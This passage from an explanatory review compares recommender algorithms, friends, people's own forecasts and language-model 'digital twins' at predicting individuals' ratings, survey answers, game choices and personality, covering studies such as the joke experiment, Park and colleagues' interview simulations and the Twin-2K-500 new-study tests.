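Here μ is the overall level of the ratings, b_u is how generously user u rates, and b_i is how popular film i is. The lists of numbers p_u and q_i describe the user's tastes and the film's characteristics. To get p_u·q_i, the algorithm multiplies each number in p_u by the matching number in q_i and adds the products.

In this example, each list needs only one number. μ is 3, and the films don't differ in popularity. Ana and Ben have a generosity of 0, and Ruth has 0.5. For taste, Ana and Ruth get 1 and Ben gets −1, while the heist and car-chase films get 1 and the musical gets −1. These values reproduce all eight known ratings. For example, Ruth's rating for the musical is 3 + 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −1) = 2.5. Her predicted rating for the car-chase film is 3 + 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 1) = 4.5.

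The algorithm starts with arbitrary numbers for the users and films, without being told that two of the films are about crime. It adjusts these numbers to reduce the squared error on known ratings, usually with a penalty on large values like the one in the regression above. One procedure fits the users' numbers while holding the films' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the predictions stop improving. With only eight ratings, the penalty would pull the prediction for Ruth back towards the average. Real systems use longer lists of numbers and can learn from millions of ratings.

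In Cronbach's terms, b_i affects stereotype accuracy, b_u affects differential elevation and p_u·q_i affects differential accuracy.

The method can't make a specific prediction for a film that nobody has rated, and it has little data on a new user. It can also fail for people with unusual tastes, because few others resemble them. On the film-rating website MovieLens, Krishnan and colleagues had active members predict another member's ratings from that member's profile. The algorithm was more accurate on average, but some people beat it. *Recommendation as Generalization* notes that even strangers could do better than the algorithm when the profile was atypical.

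### The joke experiment

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of whether an algorithm predicts people's preferences better than their friends and family do. They chose jokes because knowing someone's sense of humour ought to give a person an advantage. In one experiment, described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in Valley News (2016), both members of 61 pairs, mostly friends or relatives visiting a Chicago museum together, rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw their partner's ratings of four jokes and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight.

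The algorithm was more accurate than the partners. It had learned how people's ratings of any four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest, from a total of 454 people. In its simplest form, such an algorithm has one formula for every joke it predicts:

rating of joke 5 = a + w₁·(rating of joke 1) + … + w₄·(rating of joke 4)

The 454 people included the participants themselves, but one person among so many would barely change five numbers.

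*It's No Joke* compared an algorithm with humans at predicting which jokes people would find funniest, using 33 jokes and 75 pairs of participants. Of the participants, 71% had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm was correct 61% of the time and the humans 57%. If each prediction was a choice between two jokes, guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so neither was much better than chance.

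Both the algorithm and the partners in the museum had the target's own ratings of four jokes, but only the algorithm had data on how ratings of those jokes related to ratings of others. A friend who sees that Ruth loved a pun and hated a joke about lawyers has to guess whether she will like a joke about a boomerang, but the algorithm can learn from hundreds of other people's ratings of all three. It also applies the same weights every time, while a friend may be inconsistent.

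Much of the algorithm's advantage may come from information about how funny people in general find each joke, rather than about Ruth. The constant a depends on how funny people in general find joke 5, which a friend has to guess along with Ruth's own taste. The couples who predicted each other's tastes in food, films and kitchens were only as accurate as a rule that gave everyone the most popular rating, so an algorithm that used little more than each joke's popularity might have beaten the friends too. Showing friends the average rating of every joke would test this. If the algorithm were still more accurate, its lead would have to come from better use of the four personal ratings.

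Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the algorithm, partly because they thought a human recommender's reasoning was easier to understand.

### What the target knows and the ratings lack

An algorithm that predicts a person's judgments better than their friends do can still miss much of what makes that person's tastes different from other people's. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how much by comparing recommenders with people's forecasts of their own ratings. MovieLens had asked its members how they thought they would rate films they hadn't seen. Of 26,020 forecasts, 551 by 277 members met the study's conditions, mainly that the member rated the film at least a day after making the forecast.

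Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts with the website's own predictions and with recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings. The last column shows how often each predictor ranked two films in the same order as the member later did.

| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Member's own forecast | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 56% |
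| Newly trained recommenders | 0.54–0.59 | 64–67% |

The members' forecasts were off by 0.61 stars on average, and every recommender's were off by at least 0.72. Chen and colleagues also isolated the distinctive part of each rating by removing what the member's average and the film's average could explain. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.63 with that part, compared with 0.47 for the best recommender.

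A correlation of 0.47 accounts for about 22% of the variation in the distinctive part, compared with the 4.4% of the variation around item means that Ahn and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 on survey questions. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a person's taste in films may be easier to predict from their ratings of other films than their policy views are from a questionnaire. Still, the recommender's result shows that an algorithm can learn a meaningful amount about one person from their past ratings of similar things.

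The members predicted more accurately than the algorithms, which suggests that they used information none of the algorithms had. A member may have disliked the trailer or heard a friend praise the film. Adding the member's forecast to all the information the algorithms had reduced the squared error by 26%. Adding the member's forecasts about other films didn't have the same effect, so the missing information concerned that particular film.

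People mostly watch films they expect to like, so the 551 cases aren't typical of all films. A forecast might also influence the rating that follows, if people want to be consistent. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. The members' forecasts correlated 0.67 with those old ratings, which the forecasts couldn't have influenced. But the recommenders did as well or better on these films, which were old and had many ratings. The difference between the members and the newly trained recommenders in how well they ordered a member's films was also small enough to be due to chance.

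Asking people isn't always practical. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts.

### Language models against recommenders

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested whether language models predict a user's ratings better when given the user's written reviews as well as past scores. They gave eight models five of a user's past ratings of films, books or recipes and had them predict a sixth. Adding the reviews improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for every model in all three categories. For films, it raised the correlation for OpenAI's o3, the most improved model, by 0.147 and cut its error by 13%.

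When given the reviews, o3 predicted film ratings with a smaller error than matrix factorization did. But factorization had very little training data, because Ryu and Yanaka trained it only on the past ratings that they supplied to the language models. For books and for recipes, that meant about 5,000 ratings each, compared with up to 33 million for Chen and colleagues' recommenders. The result is good evidence that language models are useful when ratings are scarce, but it doesn't show that they would outperform a recommender trained on plenty of data.

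On books and recipes, where most ratings were at or near the maximum, the language models did worse than simply predicting the average of the user's five past ratings. Ryu and Yanaka didn't include the item's own average as a baseline, so it's unclear how much of o3's success with films came from telling good films from bad ones.

Reviews of particular items also helped more than general statements such as "I like action movies". However, language models, not users, wrote the general statements by summarising the reviews, so the comparison mainly shows that a summary loses useful detail. Reviews helped even when the past films had little in common with the new one.

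*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) proposes a test that removes the benefit of knowing which items are good. The model predicts which users in a group liked the same item more, relative to how each usually rates. Larger models didn't always do better, and personalization remained an open problem for the models of the time.

*Can you out-predict the AI?* reports an experiment in which a text classifier, a much simpler program than a language model, predicted people's reactions to social media posts more accurately than any of 27 language models. In the experiment, 1,511 Serbians reacted to 56 posts, and the language models predicted the reactions from personas covering age, region, politics, trust in institutions and taste. The classifier, which weighs the words in the persona and the post, was right 69% of the time, compared with 67%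 for the best language model. More detailed personas barely helped the language models, which were less accurate for negative posts (54.8%) than for positive ones (67.9%).

The classifier's lead probably came from supervised training on real reactions, so it is not evidence that the classifier modeled any individual participant better.

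## Language models given a person's interview or survey answers

The personas in the Serbian experiment contained only a few facts about each participant. A language model can work from a much longer record, such as an interview transcript or a few hundred survey answers. If the record includes the question whose answer is to be predicted, the researcher removes that question and its answer. The researcher then puts the record into the prompt and instructs the model to answer as the person would.

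Park and colleagues tested this method in unusual detail and published two versions of the results. The first, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The second, from November 2026, repeated the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5 and corrected several errors.

### The interviews and the test

An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews, following a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. The script has 99 questions, beginning with the participant's life story and moving on to family, work, health, money, religion and politics. GPT-4o added an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview, based on what the participant had just said. Because other researchers had designed the script, Park and colleagues couldn't tailor it to the answers they wanted to predict.

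Participants then answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, completed a 44-statement personality questionnaire and played five economic games. Two weeks later, 1,052 of them repeated everything except the interview. The model's predictions were about four points less accurate for the people who didn't return, so the published accuracies are probably a little higher than they would be for all the original participants.

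Opus predicted each participant's answers from five different kinds of information:

- demographics (age, gender, race, ideology and party)
- a short self-description that the participant had written
- the participant's other survey answers
- the interview transcript
- the transcript and the survey answers together

The model did not receive the answers it was predicting, but the survey answers it did receive could include answers to other questions on the same subject. But when the model predicted a personality trait, Park and colleagues withheld every statement about that trait.

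### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table shows how many answers each method predicted exactly on the 150 questions left after Park and colleagues removed those the interview had asked almost word for word. The last column gives each method's lead over guessing the most common answer, as a fraction of the 20.2-point lead participants had when they answered the questions again.

| Prediction | Exact answers | Gap closed |
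|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Opus with self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Opus with demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Opus with survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Opus with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 66% |
| Opus with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

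Predictions based on demographics and self-descriptions were hardly more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. The interview and the survey answers each closed half the gap, and together they closed two-thirds, so each contained some information that the other lacked. A predictor that closed the whole gap would still make some errors.

Exact agreement partly reflects knowledge of people in general, but correlations across people on each question show that Opus also distinguished between individuals. When Opus was given interviews and survey answers, these correlations averaged 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.76 and 0.88 for the participants' retest. These figures estimate correlations between the attitudes underlying the answers, so they are higher than correlations between the answers themselves. Even so, they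 are far above the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues' twins reached on newly designed studies.

Some of the accuracy comes from predicting how people answered on a particular day. Participants gave the survey answers in the prompt in the same round as the answers to be predicted, so both could reflect the same mood or carelessness. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the second round instead, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.7% with survey answers, and from 72.8% to 70.7% with interviews and survey answers together. It fell by less with interviews alone, to 68.5%, and barely changed with demographics. The second-round figures are a better estimate of how accurate a persona built now would be when used later.

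Using only survey answers and demographics, the decision trees did about as well as Opus with all the information. But they are a supervised model, trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. When trained on only 200 answers per question, they scored 69.8%, about the same as Opus with an interview. With 50, they scored 60.9%, about the same as Opus with demographics. A two-hour interview is therefore roughly as useful for prediction as 200 other people's answers to the question. If those answers already exist, the simpler decision trees are good enough.

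The best predictor was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' answers and gave each person's interview and survey answers. Both the fine-tuning and the detailed information improved its score. It scored 69.0% without fine-tuning, and 62.2% when it was fine-tuned but given only demographics. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from better knowledge of people in general, since other participants' answers show which responses are common.

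Newer models are only modestly better at this task. With interviews, GPT-4o scored 65.6%, about four points below Opus. On a smaller sample of 50 participants, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched Opus at 70%. Letting Opus reason for longer didn't help. The fine-tuned model's result shows that prompted models could make better use of the same information, but much of the remaining error probably comes from information the participants never gave.

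### The 85% figure from 2024

The 2024 version is best known for finding that the predictions were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. GPT-4o matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants reproduced 81.25% of their own, a ratio of 0.85. On this measure, giving everyone the most common answer scores about 75% and random guessing about 44%. The 85% figure includes the 27 questions that the interview had asked almost directly. Without them, GPT-4o scores 83%, compared with 88% for Opus with interviews and 92% for Opus with interviews and survey answers.

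The 2024 version also concluded that interviews were more useful than surveys, but this result depended on withholding every survey answer in the same category as the target question. In a later analysis of 100 participants, GPT-4o scored 64.0% from interviews. From survey answers, it scored 60.2% under a similar rule and 64.3% when only the answer to the target question was withheld. The stricter rule is the better test for a company that wants to ask about an unfamiliar subject, while the looser one suits a survey organisation filling gaps in its data.

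Park and two of the other researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### What makes an interview useful

A model given an interview can retrieve a survey answer that the participant already gave while talking about something else, or infer one that they never gave. To see how often each was possible, Park and colleagues had Opus read 200 participants' transcripts and label each survey answer as stated, implied or neither. The second column of the table shows how often answers were stated or implied, and the other columns show how many answers Opus predicted exactly.

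| Type of question | Stated or implied | Demographics | Survey | Interview | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 70% | 65% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Self-descriptions (18) | 72% | 45% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 26% | 62% | 69% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 24% | 61% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 79% |

Predictions from interviews were more accurate than predictions from demographics by 15 points for facts and 21 for self-descriptions (such as how happy or healthy people say they are), but by only five for political attitudes and four for social ones. About two-thirds of the interview's advantage comes from the 53 questions on facts and self-descriptions. The overall accuracy of 69.4% therefore overstates how much an interview helps predict a judgment like Ruth's view on deportation. A person's answers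 to other attitude questions are a better source for predicting such judgments.

Models can rarely retrieve attitudes, because participants had stated their answer outright for only 1% to 2% of the attitude questions, compared with 32% of the factual questions. Inferences range from nearly certain to little more than guesses. Someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years has no supervisor at work, and someone who distrusts banks and uses a credit union probably has little confidence in banks. But the inference label also covers guessing a participant's view on the death penalty from her remark that she is very liberal, and a demographic persona that includes ideology would support much the same guess.

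Even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied, predictions from interviews were about five points more accurate than predictions from demographics, so retrieval and clear inference don't explain the whole benefit. Park and colleagues don't know why, but weak hints may add up. Ruth may never say anything that reveals whether she trusts the press, but twenty remarks about neighbours, doctors and bosses could together make one answer more likely.

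When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the questions and answers from each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened interviews kept about three-quarters of the full interviews' lead over demographics. The first 24 minutes of an interview might not work as well, because they would be mostly about life story and family, while a random fifth of the conversation still touches on most of its subjects.

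The participants' own wording mattered even less. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o replace each transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking. Accuracy was 68.7%, less than a percentage point lower than with the full transcript. Ryu and Yanaka's summaries of reviews lost more accuracy, probably because they reduced opinions of particular films or books to general statements, while Park and colleagues' summaries kept the details.

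Using the transcript well seems to require a language model. Park and colleagues also converted each interview into a list of numbers representing its meaning and gave that list to the decision trees. The trees scored 61.6%, no better than they did with demographics alone.

### Economic games

Participants' choices in the games were much harder to predict. Besides the dictator game, they played the trust game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player sends part of three dollars to another, who receives triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. The two players' decisions count as separate games. In the public goods game, four players contribute to a pot that doubles and is split equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or to try to earn more at the other's expense.

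Averaged over the five games, the error with interviews alone was 0.28, the same as for predicting the average choice for everyone. Opus's error did not vary by more than chance with the kind of information it received, and Park and colleagues conclude that no version of Opus predicted better than the sample average. The fine-tuned open model had a lower error, 0.24, but only because it predicted almost the same choices for everybody.

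Two ways of computing the correlation give opposite impressions of whether interviews helped.

| Correlation | Demographics | Interview | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across games, for each person | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Across people, for each game | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The first row mostly measures whether Opus knew which games lead people to give larger amounts, and its scores there were worse with interviews. The second row measures whether Opus could tell generous players from less generous ones. Interviews helped slightly here, though a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.66 (the square root of 0.44).

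Opus's predictions from interviews and survey answers correlated slightly with people's real choices (0.11), but they didn't reduce the error because they varied too much from person to person. At that correlation, predictions have a smaller squared error than the average only if they vary less than 22% as widely as the real choices. Opus's varied 55% as widely. The 22% limit applies to squared error, not average error, but excessive spread affects both.

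The interviews also contained very little information about how participants would choose. Opus found a basis for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases. With no information about the player, it sent half the money in the trust game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Participants sent 68%, contributed 74% and cooperated 64% of the time. When given interviews, Opus cooperated 75% of the time but sent and contributed almost the same amounts as before.

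### Personality from interviews and other text

With demographics alone, Opus reached a correlation of 0.73 with participants' personality scores. Park and colleagues compute this correlation within each person, over only five trait scores, and then average it over everyone, so it mostly reflects how people's traits usually rank from highest to lowest.

Another measure, Cohen's kappa, suggests that predictions from demographics captured almost nothing about individuals' personalities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On single statements in the personality questionnaire, it was 0.03 with demographics, 0.14 with interviews and 0.25 with interviews and survey answers. Participants' agreement with their own earlier answers was only 0.41, so answers to single statements are also quite noisy.

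The within-person correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.86. This increase is more informative than either figure alone, because the order that traits usually follow across people raises both. The average error fell from 0.65 to 0.47 points, about halfway to the retest error of 0.30. Together, these changes show that the interviews and survey answers contained information about the individuals.

Interviews alone gave almost the same correlation as survey answers (0.83 versus 0.82) but a larger error (0.57 versus 0.49). When Opus worked from an interview, it exaggerated the differences between a person's traits, and it misjudged the traits' overall level more than it did with survey answers. The survey answers included the participant's ratings on the other four traits, which presumably showed how that person tends to use the scale.

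The correlation across people, which an average profile can't inflate, was 0.56 with interviews and 0.86 for the retest. The estimates account for about 31% of the variance between people. Youyou and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.56 for their algorithm based on Facebook Likes, while Marengo and Settanni found 0.18 to 0.31 for language models that inferred personality from social media activity. The studies used different people and questionnaires, so the comparison is rough.

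How well a text reveals a trait seems to depend on what the text is about. In the GPT-4o results, the correlation across people was 0.68 for neuroticism, 0.39 for openness and 0.35 for agreeableness. The interview script covers stress, depression and coping, and the transcripts contained or implied the answers to 84% of the statements about neuroticism but only 29% of those about openness. Facebook Likes, which mostly concern tastes and interests, predict openness better than neuroticism.

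Liu and colleagues also examined how language models use a person's answers on a personality questionnaire to predict their answers on other psychological scales. In their written reasoning, the models first turned the numerical answers into a short description of the person, then inferred the new answers from that description. The models identified the same important traits as algorithms trained on the data, but didn't distinguish between more and less informative statements about the same trait.

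Adding these descriptions to the original scores improved the predictions. The models produced the descriptions from the scores, so the descriptions can't contain new facts about a person and must help by making the existing information easier to use. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models can precisely predict individuals' traits, but their main figure, more than 88%, measures how well the models reproduced the pattern of correlations between scales, not how accurate the predictions were for any one person.

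### Longer records of public figures

For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours per person. GPT-4.1 used material from the older interviews of 100 of these people to answer questions from their most recent ones. Other language models then judged how closely its answers matched each person's actual answers.

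Interviews helped, but the model already had a lot of information about these people. Given only a name, it answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about the person correctly, and with 1,000 earlier answers it reached 89.3%. A name would be almost useless for predicting an ordinary person's answers, so the study can't show how accurate the method would be for ordinary people, and it may understate how much an interview would add.

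The model's responses were closer to the person's real ones when it had the ten earlier answers most relevant to each question (3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) than when it had 100 random answers (3.38). Contradictions were less common with longer records. According to Claude, one of the three judges, 19.9% of the responses contradicted known facts about the person when the model had only a name, compared with 12.4% when it had 1,000 answers.

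The judges disagreed widely, however. GPT-4o found contradictions in only 7.1% of the name-only responses, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judges. The main comparison covered eight methods, but none was a baseline that answered as a typical public figure would, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity is specific to the person. For example, many musicians might describe their first album similarly.

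## Digital twins answering new questions

Most questions in the General Social Survey concern familiar subjects such as religion, voting and trust in institutions. Companies that buy digital twins usually want to know how a person would react to something new, such as a product, headline or rule that didn't exist when that person filled in a questionnaire. Researchers at Columbia University tested twins of the same Americans on well-known experiments and later on new studies. The twins looked almost as reliable as the people themselves on the well-known experiments, but on the new studies they looked barely better than a language model given no information about individual participants.

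### The first test of Twin-2K-500

Toubia and colleagues collected the data for their twins in four rounds in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first round, 2,058 completed all four, which took them almost two and a half hours in total. The first three rounds contained 500 questions:

- 279 on personality
- 85 testing cognitive abilities, such as logic and financial knowledge
- 34 on economic preferences, such as patience and attitude to risk
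- 14 on demographics
- 48 from 16 classic experiments on errors of judgment
- 40 on whether the participant would buy a product at a given price

The twins received the participants' answers on personality, abilities, economic preferences and demographics. They then predicted the answers to the 88 questions about experiments and products, which the participants answered again in the fourth round. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, about 88% of the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers. Accuracy varied little across eleven combinations of model and prompt, from 67.9% to 71.9%.

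The twins did less well at reproducing the experiments' results, showing only about half of the known effects. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. The twins also failed to reproduce participants' gaps in knowledge. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins correctly answered 54, compared with about 10% of participants, so the twins' answers can't show which participants knew the number.

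### Nineteen new studies

The favourable result left two doubts. Toubia and colleagues hadn't compared the twins with personas built from demographics alone, so it was unclear what the other 400 or so answers contributed. The experiments were also famous enough that a language model's training data could have included descriptions of them.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) addressed both in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a later version of their mega-study. *Science Advances* later published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*. Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how people feel about algorithms that screen job applicants and whether they would share a particular article. The researchers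 publicly registered these outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick the favorable ones afterwards.

Each twin now received its participant's answers to all 500 original questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The table compares the twins with predictions based on less information.

| Prediction | Normalized accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9 | 0.00 |
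| Language model told nothing about the person | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| Language model with all 500 answers | 74.8 | 0.20 |

Almost all of the twins' lead over random answers comes from the model's general information about people. Adding the other 486 answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could be chance. But it also raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation, up from about 2%.

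A model given no information about the participants should have a correlation of zero. The model's correlation was 0.08 because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its predictions changed with the version. Some of the twins' correlation of 0.20 may also come from these differences.

Peng and colleagues raised the correlation slightly, to 0.23, by removing most of the randomness from the model's choice of words. A summary one-tenth the length of the full record worked about as well. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not help.

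The twins' average answer to a question differed from the participants' average by about a third of a standard deviation. The average answer of roughly ten randomly chosen people would be about as close. Ten people are easy to find for most products, which weakens the objection that an item-mean baseline needs data a company doesn't have.

Peng and colleagues also trained decision trees for each outcome on other participants' answers to the same question. Even with full questionnaire records from 650 people, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as trees trained on about 180 people when compared by correlation, or about 75 when compared by accuracy. Twins can therefore save a researcher from running a fair-sized survey, but the predictions would be weak either way. In the lens model's terms, the trees' low correlation even with the most data suggests that the answers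 to these questions have low predictability from the 500 answers participants had already given.

The twins seemed to do better when an experiment was well known. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with the preselected option, in a classic experiment on defaults but not in a new one. A model trained on descriptions of an experiment can reproduce its average result without being able to predict which participants would show the effect.

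### How much of an answer is specific to the person and the question

A correlation of 0.20 could mean that the twins miss a lot or that people's answers are too erratic to predict. Ahn and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by splitting each answer in three steps.

Suppose people's average answer on deportation is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ruth answers 80. The first step separates the item mean of 50 from Ruth's deviation of 30. If her answers over many occasions would average 74, the second step divides that deviation into 24 points of stable signal and 6 points of noise. If she also answers questions of all kinds 4 points higher than other people do, the third step divides the stable signal into 4 points that belong to her in general and 20 that belong to her view of deportation:

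80 = 50 (item mean) + 4 (person) + 20 (person and question) + 6 (noise)

Researchers can't split one answer's deviation exactly into its parts, but they can use repeated answers from many people to estimate how much each part varies. Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They estimated that 54.8% of the variation in deviations was specific to the person and the question, 6.4% was general to the person, and 38.8% was noise.

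The 6.4% includes only a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers across unrelated questions, which is rarely informative. General facts about a person may therefore be more useful than they would seem from this figure. Conservatism, for example, would make Ruth's answer on deportation higher than average and her answer on gun control lower. Those deviations would cancel out in her overall average and count as specific to each question, even though her conservatism explains both.

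The twins recovered about 10% of the stable question-specific variation and 32% of the general variation. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% and 88%. Someone who had already asked participants these questions could therefore have predicted most of what the twins missed.

Ahn and colleagues found the same weakness in four datasets. Besides the two from Columbia, they used predictions for the 2016 American National Election Studies, a political survey, and for SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The accuracy figures are comparable only within a row, because scoring differs between datasets.

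| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Columbia studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The oldest model, GPT-3, explained the largest share of individual differences when predicting four political attitudes, which suggests that the questions mattered more than the model. It still did worse than the baseline, partly because its predictions varied as much between people as the real answers did. That was too much variation for predictions that had a correlation of about 0.33 with those answers.

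### Missing information or poor use of it

The twins may have had too little relevant information or used it badly. To find out how much relevant information the records contained, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, to the questionnaire answers behind the personas. For each question, they estimated the weights from other participants' answers and then predicted the deviations of people left out of the fitting.

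The regression explained 15.35% of the variation in deviations on the Twin-2K-500 questions and 9.00% on the new studies, while the language model explained 5.28% and 4.44%. The regression had an advantage because the language model never saw anyone's answers to the questions it was predicting. Still, the result suggests that the records contained at least two to three times as much usable information as the model extracted.

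About 61% of the variation on the Twin-2K-500 questions was stable, so the regression captured only a quarter of what a perfect predictor could. A more flexible method might extract more from the records. Still, both problems seem to have limited the twins' accuracy: their records contained little information about many of the questions, and the model made poor use of what there was.

The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific variation on policies, but less than 1% on other matters, probably because the records contained more information relevant to the policy questions. A person's party, ideology and religion, which the persona includes, have much more bearing on their view of deportation than on whether they think a surgeon made the right decision.

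Adding detail to the persona helped. In the new studies, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. None of the other models or prompts that Peng and colleagues tried did better.

Fine-tuning often made predictions worse. Peng and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the original questionnaires. Its predictions for the new studies then varied almost as widely as real answers (93% of the human spread, up from 63%), which made the sample as a whole look more realistic. But the model mostly assigned the extra variation to the wrong people, and the question-specific variation that its predictions recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

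That seems to contradict the interview study, where a fine-tuned open model gave the best predictions. The difference may be that Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. SocSci210 shows how much this matters. One version of a model trained on 170 of its studies explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations in those studies, perhaps partly because it had memorized answers, but only 0.7% in the 40 studies it hadn't seen. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.5% in the first group and 1.8% in the second.

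In one exception, Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 personas with known answers, apparently to the target questions, and its recovery fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. The reason is unclear because they trained the model only lightly and published few details.

### Results from other panels

The Dutch study *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* tested newer models on more conventional questions. It used data from the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same households repeatedly for years. In one of the study's two tasks, the models predicted how 500 people answered recurring questionnaires in 2023, on subjects such as health, family, work, religion and politics. The personas came from one-off surveys on other topics that the same people had completed before then.

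With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 47.8% of the time. With 34 background facts, such as age and income, it reached 50.7%. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers and the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question brought it to 53.1%. The best of the twelve combinations of model and persona used Gemini 3 Flash and scored 53.6%. The study didn't compare these scores with predicting the most common answer for everyone, so even the best score may be no better than that.

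The personas were most accurate on questions that people answer alike and for people whose answers follow a common pattern. Guessing the average answer would also be most accurate for those questions and people. The researchers also grouped the participants by the similarity of their answers, then grouped the personas in the same way. In nearly every setting, the two groupings agreed no more than expected by chance. Someone using the personas to divide customers into types would probably find types that don't exist among the real people.

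Other studies also report weak correlations across people. Ahn and colleagues cite Stojanov (2026), who matched personas to individual survey participants and found average correlations between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on what the persona contained. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found a median correlation of 0.028 for digital twins. Two other findings fit this pattern. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a model with no persona gets many answers right because one answer dominates. Moon and colleagues studied how much of a product people buy and found that no model beat a baseline that copied the overall distribution of purchases.

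### Why the interview study found so much more

The interview study is the outlier among these results. Given people's interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 72.8% of their General Social Survey answers exactly, 13.5 percentage points more than guessing the most common answer would have. By contrast, the twins in Ahn and colleagues' comparison did worse than predicting the average on every dataset.

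The choice of measure helps explain why twins built from the same records looked good to Toubia and colleagues, who used accuracy, and poor to Peng and colleagues, who also used the correlation across people. Park and colleagues' result is also strong on correlation. Their figure of 0.76 on yes-or-no questions is the correlation between underlying attitudes. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between the answers themselves on an evenly split question, still far above the twins' 0.20.

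Park and colleagues also repeated a test that the twins had failed. The test is whether a model's answers are closer to the person's or to those the same model gives without any information about the person. In the new Columbia studies, the twins' answers were closer to the uninformed model's (17.5 points away on average, out of 100) than to the participants' (25.2 points). The test is a little harsh because noise in people's answers keeps even a perfect predictor some distance from them. In the interview study, Opus with demographics alone agreed with the uninformed model 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. With interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the uninformed model (64%).

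Newer models probably explain only a small part of the gap. Even GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 behind the twins, did 6.3 points better than guessing the most common answer when given the interviews. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro brought no gain on the new Columbia studies, and GPT-5.4 gained little from personas in the Dutch panel. But none of these studies tested a model as recent as Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions, so newer models could explain more of the gap.

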